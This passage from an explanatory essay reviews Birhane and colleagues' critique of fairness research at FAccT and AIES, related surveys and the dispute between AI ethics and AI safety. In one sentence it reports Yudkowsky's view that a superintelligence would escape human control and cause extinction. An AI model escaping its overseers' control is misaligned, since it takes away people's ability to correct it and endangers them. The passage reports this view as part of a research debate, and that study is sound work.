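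Birhane and colleagues make recommendations throughout the paper, without numbering them. They want researchers to start from concrete uses and people's lived experience, name those who are harmed, focus on structural and historical causes, involve the affected communities, and ask whether a system should be used at all. Some of these recommendations are much easier to act on than others.

An author can name who is harmed in one sentence, a reviewer can check this in a minute, and a conference could add a question about it to the submission form. But authors can comply without changing anything else. Taskesen's team named the racial groups they compared, and doing so didn't help them notice the problem with arrests.

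Starting from a concrete use is harder for theorists, whose results are supposed to hold in many settings. Still, a reviewer can fairly ask them which decision a result is meant for and who suffers if an assumption fails. Kannan and colleagues came close to answering these questions in their page of limitations, and another paragraph on who would miss out under a high cut-off would have mostly answered them. Including lived experience takes more work because someone has to talk to people about their experiences.

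Birhane and colleagues want researchers to discuss structural and historical causes, but it's unclear how much discussion would be enough. Fogliato's team discussed segregation, distrust of the police and the neglect of Black victims, and Birhane and colleagues still wanted the history of Memphis. Reviewers can't apply a standard like that consistently. They could apply a narrower rule that anyone who trains or tests a system on records about people must explain who made the records and why. That rule would have exposed the main weakness of the COMPAS papers.

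Krafft and colleagues show what it takes to involve communities. They built their Algorithmic Equity Toolkit in Seattle between March 2019 and March 2020 with the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington and two other civil rights groups, one that preserves the history of the wartime incarceration of Japanese Americans and one that defends the rights of Muslims. They also paid three panels of activists to criticise drafts. The panels represented racial justice groups, immigrants' rights groups and people who had been in prison.

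The team had planned to write for city officials, but its partners' influence led it to write for community organisers instead and cut back the explanations of machine learning. The finished kit has a definition of AI, a flowchart for deciding whether a technology fits that definition, a worksheet for breaking a system down into its parts, and questions to ask officials and vendors, such as whether operators learn how accurate the system is.

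All this took a year and money from two institutions, and the team still couldn't afford translations. Later efforts have been on a similar scale. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* spent 18 months on a toolkit that asks developers to consult the people most affected before they deploy a system. Lack of expertise is another obstacle. The Eticas Foundation, which helps communities run their own audits, found that even experienced organisers often don't know the specifics of AI. Toolkits can help, and Amnesty International UK's *New Amnesty toolkit arms activists to hold states and tech giants accountable* announces another for investigating AI in welfare, policing, healthcare and education.

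A lone author with a deadline can't do what Krafft's team did, and it is too late for a reviewer to ask for it once the work is finished. A conference can do more, because it can pay community members to review papers and can publish work whose main product is a tool for the public, as FAccT did with the team's paper.

Any author can ask whether a system should be used at all, but few have the power to decide. Rodolfa's team had some influence because they were building for a particular office and could choose a supportive purpose over a punitive one. Taskesen's team had no say over what Broward County did with COMPAS. In Seattle, a 2017 law requires the city to list its surveillance technologies, report on their effects and take public comments before the city council decides whether to approve them. The toolkit's questions are useful there because the law requires someone to consider them.

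## How AI ethics and AI safety researchers responded

Researchers who cite the review tend to treat its verdict as established and move on to their own arguments. *Performative Ethics From Within the Ivory Tower* (McFadden and Alvarez, 2024), published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, cites it on the harm done by theoretical abstraction and to support a call for researchers to examine their own place in systems of oppression. The article is more radical than the review. McFadden and Alvarez argue that abstraction lets researchers "discover" discrimination in a model and blame the model instead of themselves. They also think a fair society would have to abolish systems such as capitalism and white supremacy, because technology built within those systems will uphold them.

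McFadden and Alvarez also warn that an author can name racism or intersectionality without engaging critically with it. They don't direct this at Birhane and colleagues, but it is a fair criticism of the "explicit" label, which a paper receives just for naming the people who suffer.

In *A multidomain relational framework to guide institutional AI research and adoption*, Straub, Morgan and colleagues (2023) quote the review's judgement that attention to marginalised groups "remained shallow". They apply this criticism only to AIES papers, though the review made it about both conferences. They agree that researchers have neglected important topics, but focus on confusion over terms as the cause. They argue that machine learning researchers and ethicists mean different things by "fairness", and that few people connect the concepts that are easy to measure with those that aren't. To address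 this, they propose a framework that sorts concepts into operational, epistemic and normative domains. Birhane and colleagues might not welcome it, since they quote Heinz von Foerster's view that ethics is about down-to-earth problems and not about categories and taxonomies.

*Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics* (2024) cites the review for the claim that AI's effects on marginalised people get less study than abstract and traditionally Western concerns.

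*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) sorts FAccT and AIES papers by the risks they address. It reports a heavy skew towards discrimination, toxicity and exclusion, and describes this as in line with the review. This is an odd citation, because the review's main criticism was that about seven in ten papers ignored unequal harm or barely mentioned it. Both findings could be true, since a risk can be the most common subject in a field and still be treated superficially. But a reader who knew the review only from this citation would think it had found too much attention to discrimination.

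None of these authors tests the review's labels, and as of December 2026 nobody seems to have repeated the annotation on papers published after 2021. It is therefore unclear whether the improvement that seemed to be starting in 2021 has continued. The literature has since more than tripled, from the 526 papers that Birhane and colleagues analysed to the 1,770 that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected from the two conferences up to July 2025.

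### Other reviews of the same research

Several other teams have surveyed this literature with different questions. They weren't replying to the review, but their results bear on it.

The nearest comparison, *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain et al., 2022), appeared at the same year's conference and coded the FAccT papers of 2018 to 2021 by topic, method and dataset. It found that 69% concerned fairness, 26% transparency and 26% accountability (a paper could have more than one topic). Most of the fairness papers dealt with unequal outcomes between social groups. This fits the review's count, in which about three quarters of FAccT papers at least mentioned disparate impact. FAccT researchers were clearly interested in group disparities. If their work was shallow, the problem was how they studied those disparities, which a count of topics can't show.

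Laufer and colleagues also report how many FAccT papers used the COMPAS dataset, a figure missing from the review. Of the 75 papers that used an off-the-shelf dataset, 13 (17.3%) used COMPAS. Those 13 are about 6% of the 224 papers the team downloaded. The complaint about researchers who used the COMPAS data without asking where it came from can therefore apply to only a small part of FAccT's output, though AIES papers would add to the total.

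The team also emailed 918 FAccT authors, reviewers and organisers, of whom 60 filled in a questionnaire. Because the respondents were few and self-selected, the results show which opinions existed but not how common they were. Several respondents made criticisms much like those of Birhane and colleagues, faulting FAccT for failing to "address actual problems with impacted communities" and for making small improvements to technologies that it ought to question.

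Other respondents would probably have disliked the review. One objected to people who viewed research through an "ideological prism" instead of a scientific one, and another had heard colleagues speak of engineers with "true disdain". A third asked whether FAccT wanted to be a community that does things or one that complains about them. Respondents rated FAccT's wider impact highest in criminal justice and hiring. This counts somewhat against the review's account of the COMPAS papers, although the ratings were opinions from inside the field, not evidence of changes in the courts.

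In *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023), Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues asked where the people in the data live. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Of 416 FAccT papers from 2018 to 2022, they analysed the 128 that had human participants from an identifiable country, including people in existing datasets. In 84% of these, all the participants were Western, and in 63% they were all from the US. Researchers contribute to this by reusing the same few datasets. Thirteen papers, for example, used the same records of 1,000 German borrowers. *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (2026) compares the 84% with 76% at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, and 37% at ICWSM, a conference on the web and social media.

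This supports the complaint that the field treats Western experience as universal, but it concerns different people. A study of Black defendants in Florida could get the review's "explicit" label and still count as entirely Western. Birhane and colleagues had no label for country, and most of their examples are American.

Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, came closer to measuring what the review's labels missed. They studied intersectionality, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's term for how systems such as racism and patriarchy combine, for instance against Black women. They checked 30 AI fairness papers related to the idea for six themes from the theory, using three or four questions per theme. A theme counted as present if a paper addressed at least one of its questions. By this lenient test, 83% of the papers dealt with social inequality,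 but only 57% with social context and 53% with power.

Many of the papers reduced the theory to dividing people into smaller subgroups. One team applied it by joining the "Ethnic" and "Marital" columns of a dataset into a new variable, "EthnicMarital". If only about half the papers on a theory of power discuss power, the share in the whole field is probably lower. This is better evidence for the review's claim about missing context than the review's own count of agnostic and weak papers.

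Ovalle and colleagues also report a result that doesn't fit the argument against abstraction. In their sample, 60% of theoretical papers discussed power, compared with a quarter of empirical ones. There were only ten theoretical papers, and "theoretical" isn't quite the same as "abstract" in the review's sense. Still, working with real data evidently didn't lead most of these researchers to think about who holds power. Attention to power did seem to go with reading about intersectionality. Of the papers that cited that literature, 64% discussed power, compared with 25% of those that didn't.

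*Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) covers 189 papers on bias from FAccT, general AI conferences and other venues. It reports that researchers understand bias narrowly and mostly in terms of gender. In the 2022 review's sample of ethics conference papers, race came up slightly more often than gender, so research at those conferences may have been broader in this respect than research in the rest of the field.

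*Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of anti-Blackness and AI safety, draws on the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 2.5% came from FAccT, AIES and a third ethics conference. Even if every paper at FAccT and AIES met the review's standards, most AI researchers would still publish elsewhere.

### The dispute with AI safety

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems under control and in line with human intentions. Birhane and colleagues touch on it only once, when they worry that speculation about superintelligence comes "at the expense of currently existing harms to actual people".

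The remark is part of a dispute that extends well beyond the review. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) reduce the dispute to two arguments, one against each field.

Critics of AI safety call it a distraction. They think that work on improbable catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from harms that are already happening, mostly to marginalised people, and delays justice for them until someone has dealt with the speculative risks.

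AI safety researchers base their answer on the stakes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that superintelligence could turn out extremely well or catastrophically, so aligning it with human interests has to come first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another founder of the field, disputes that catastrophe is improbable. He expects any superintelligence built with current methods to escape human control and cause human extinction, which would also kill people at the margins. If either is right, researchers can't wait for documented victims, the evidence that *Gender Shades* and the other studies the review admires relied on.

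Part of this disagreement is about probabilities, which studies of past harm won't settle. But the claim of distraction also implies that the money and attention would otherwise have gone to present harms, and evidence could help test that. Counts of papers don't help much. Roytburg and Miller found almost equal numbers at the 12 conferences they studied (2,959 purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety), so safety papers had not displaced ethics papers. However, two of the 12 conferences, FAccT and AIES, focus on ethics, and the figures leave out funding and press coverage, which are mostly what concerns the critics.

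Critics of AI ethics argue that its recommendations are hard to act on. A call for justice or inclusion may be right, but it doesn't specify what an engineer should change in a model or its training. This is a partly fair criticism of the review's open-ended call for historical context. But some recommendations are meant for courts and legislators rather than engineers, and these can be precise, such as "Don't score defendants." Safety researchers have a similar problem when they propose to align AI with human values, because someone has to decide whose values those are.

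Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways in which researchers handle the tension. Some try to discredit the other side (radical confrontation). Some refuse to discuss the differences (disengagement). Others share conferences and committees but keep to their own agendas (compartmentalised coexistence), for example by agreeing that one group will handle fairness and the other alignment. Still others state their disagreements openly and work together on shared problems (critical bridging). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour critical bridging, though they concede that confrontation may be more useful where a compromise would only help companies look responsible. The review seems closest to disengagement, since it dismisses the subject in a single passing remark.

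### How far apart the two fields are

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the divide. They began with 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model discard the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. They then scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list. A paper with keywords from only one list was "pure" safety or "pure" ethics, and any other paper was mixed. They scored authors the same way, across all their papers. They found that 83.1% of the links between co-authors connected people in the same community.

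The safety and ethics labels are rough. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "algorithmic accountability" is on the ethics list, so a paper on explaining loan refusals to applicants could get either label, depending on its wording. The network included only the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, and 51% of them were mixed.

That makes the 83.1% hard to interpret. Roytburg and Miller describe it as collaboration between authors "exclusively focused" on one field, but this can't be right. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never share a paper, because every paper contains a keyword from at least one field, and that keyword would disqualify the author from the other field. A count of pure authors alone would therefore put 100% of links within one community.

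The other figures suggest that the mixed authors went into one group or the other, presumably the one they leaned towards. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links stay within safety and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay within ethics. So of every 1,000 links that involve a safety researcher, 735 stay within safety and 265 go to ethics researchers. Those 265 are the other 31.8% of ethics researchers' links, so ethics researchers must have about 833 links in total, 568 of them within ethics. That puts 1,303 of 1,568 links within a community, or exactly 83.1%, with none left over for a separate mixed group.

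On that reading, people tend to write with others who lean the same way, and many have worked on both subjects. The tendency is still strong, because only about half the links would fall within a community if people ignored the divide when choosing co-authors. However, the labelling method produces some of this tendency, since co-authors are labelled partly by the papers they share.

The study's other measures show a smaller gap. A chain of at most five co-author links connects a safety researcher to an ethics researcher in 16.9% of cases, compared with 23.6% for two safety researchers and 15.0% for two ethics researchers. A few well-connected people provide many of the links between the fields: the top 1% of authors are on 58% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure was still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random, so most of this concentration has little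 to do with the two fields.

Roytburg and Miller published the study in July 2026 in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose conference is meant for both fields. They want the fields to share benchmarks, such as a test that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats groups fairly.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared what the fields write about. To the 1,770 ethics papers they added 1,780 on safety, from an earlier survey and from the websites of 35 organisations and some individual researchers. One of the two read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three risks and up to three remedies. They found that the fields often work on the same problem for different reasons:

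| Shared problem | What AI ethics papers look at | What AI safety papers look at |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining AI decisions | Whether the people affected can understand and act on the explanation | How to understand, monitor and control a model's inner workings |
| Flawed benchmarks | Fair and equitable outcomes | Robustness, misuse and uncontrollable abilities |
| Weak governance | Who is liable and accountable | Whether systems stay reliable throughout their use |
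| Opaque training data | Where the data came from, including copyrighted or abusive material | What the model memorises and how well it generalises |
| Data that changes over time | Loss of fairness | Loss of performance |

Abstracts from the two fields have also become more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that this may be partly because AI writing tools make everyone's prose more similar.

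Only one person annotated the papers, so agreement between annotators can't be measured, and an abstract doesn't show how thoroughly a paper treats a problem. The sample of safety papers also leaves out blog posts, although much of the newest safety research appears on forums such as LessWrong. But some of the differences are too large for these limitations to explain. Safety papers contain little on understanding or reducing bias, and ethics papers don't examine how to monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, as Birhane and colleagues want everyone to do, while safety researchers almost never do.
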